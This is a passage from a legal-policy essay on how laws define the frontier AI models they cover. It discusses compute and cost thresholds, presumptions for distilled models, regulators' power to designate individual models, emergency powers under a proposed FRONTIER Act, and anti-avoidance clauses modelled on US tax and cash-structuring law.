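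The final version would have become narrower. At the rental price assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $110 million, so the cost test excludes hardly anything at first. If $c$ is the cost of 10²⁶ operations in millions of dollars, the smallest run that the law covers is

$$10^{26} \times \max\left(1,\ \frac{100}{c}\right)$$

If prices halved every two years (an invented rate), $c$ would be 27.5 after four years and the effective threshold would be 3.6 × 10²⁶. From 2027, a state agency could have lowered the compute figure, but that would have achieved little because the fixed cost test would still have exempted cheaper runs.

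Both versions would have covered the weather model, because they applied to any "artificial intelligence model" above the line. SB 53 corrected this by requiring a frontier model to be a foundation model as well as to exceed 10²⁶ operations. The foundation-model requirement is a better addition than the cost test, because it excludes models that lack the relevant danger rather than models that became cheaper to build. It is still imperfect, because a model trained only on virus genomes could be narrow and very dangerous. That is why President Biden's order had a separate, lower threshold for biological data.

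A definition that covered general-purpose models above 10²⁶ operations, as well as any model that passed the network test, would sort all six models correctly. Regulators would still have to find and test the distilled and unlocked models, but the law would apply to the other three dangerous models without a test.

### Presumptions and the power to designate a model

A rebuttable presumption reduces needless coverage without changing the threshold. In the EU, the European Commission must send the developer a draft decision and let it respond before rejecting a rebuttal. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. This procedure would help the developer of a large but weak chatbot, but it cannot bring in the distilled model because it can only remove models from coverage.

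A legislature could presume that any model trained mainly on a covered model's outputs is also covered, unless its developer shows that it is much less capable. The distilled model would then be covered from the start, while a firm that distilled a small translation program could have it exempted by submitting a few test results. Unlike New York's abandoned distillation clause, this presumption would specify who has to produce the evidence.

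Regulators who can designate individual models can address dangers that the drafters of a general definition did not anticipate. The European Commission, for example, could designate the distilled model after learning of it. But designation works best as a backup, because officials must find and assess the model before its developer has any new duties.

In June 2026, lacking a suitable power, the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which effectively forced the company to withdraw the model from the public (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). Bullock leaves open whether the danger justified the order, but criticises the government for relying on powers not designed for AI and for giving Anthropic no due process.

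The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Trahan's office. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order.

These limits address much of Bullock's criticism, but the power applies only to a "frontier developer". The distilled model's developer has never trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the secretary could not use the power against it, even if the model proved dangerous. An emergency power meant to cover models that the definition misses should not depend on that definition. The bill would also make this power the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

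### Anti-avoidance clauses

An anti-avoidance clause applies to arrangements rather than models. US tax law has the best-developed example, the economic substance doctrine, which grew partly out of the 1935 Supreme Court case *Gregory v. Helvering*. Evelyn Gregory wanted to take shares out of a company she owned without paying dividend tax. She created a second company, moved the shares into it, and dissolved it after six days. Every step matched the statute's wording on corporate reorganisations, but the Court disregarded the arrangement because it had no business purpose.

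Congress wrote the doctrine into the tax code in 2010. Where it is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax, *and* the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. Some courts had previously accepted either condition alone. Requiring both makes it easier for the government to disregard a transaction.

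Critics object that Congress did not define when the doctrine is relevant, so companies can't be sure which ordinary tax planning is safe. The penalty for getting it wrong is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction, and relying in good faith on a lawyer's advice is no defence. Supporters reply, as defenders of the *Howey* test do, that promoters would design transactions around a precise boundary.

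Since 1986, US law has banned splitting cash transactions to avoid the $10,000 reporting requirement. The ban depends only on the person's purpose and applies even if the money is legal. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler had bought several bank cheques for less than $10,000 each to pay a casino debt. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew that splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within the year.

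The government then enforced the ban against people who only wanted to avoid paperwork. In 2013 the tax authorities seized about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa and regularly made deposits of less than $10,000. Prosecutors never charged her, and she eventually got the money back. In 2019 Congress restricted such seizures to money that came from a crime or had been split up to conceal a crime.

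An AI clause should therefore follow the tax rule and consider effects as well as purpose. It might read:

> In deciding whether this Act covers a model or developer, the agency shall disregard any division of training, transfer between persons or choice of training method if a main purpose was to avoid coverage and it did not substantially reduce what the resulting models can do when used together.

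This would stop two sister companies from each doing half of a training run to stay below California's threshold. It would also cover the flagship's owner if the owner paid a shell company to distil the flagship and then sold the result. A developer that stopped training at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and accepted a weaker model would not be covered, even if its emails showed that it wanted to avoid the law, because stopping early would have reduced the model's danger as well as its training compute.

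The clause would not cover the distilled model if its developer only wanted a model that was cheap to run. In that case the developer has outpaced the definition rather than gamed it, and the law needs a better definition, such as the presumption for distilled models. The clause would not cover the unlocked model either, because its maker wanted to remove refusals and had no need to avoid a law that never covered it.

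An anti-avoidance clause would take away some of the certainty that a compute threshold gives honest developers, because almost any engineering choice can lower the compute figure and so might be mistaken for avoidance. The agency could restore much of that certainty by ruling in advance on a developer's plans, as SEC staff do with no-action letters. The law could also apply a finding of avoidance only to future duties unless the developer had concealed the arrangement. A company that misjudged the clause would then have to write a safety report, but it would not face an automatic penalty like the one in the tax code.
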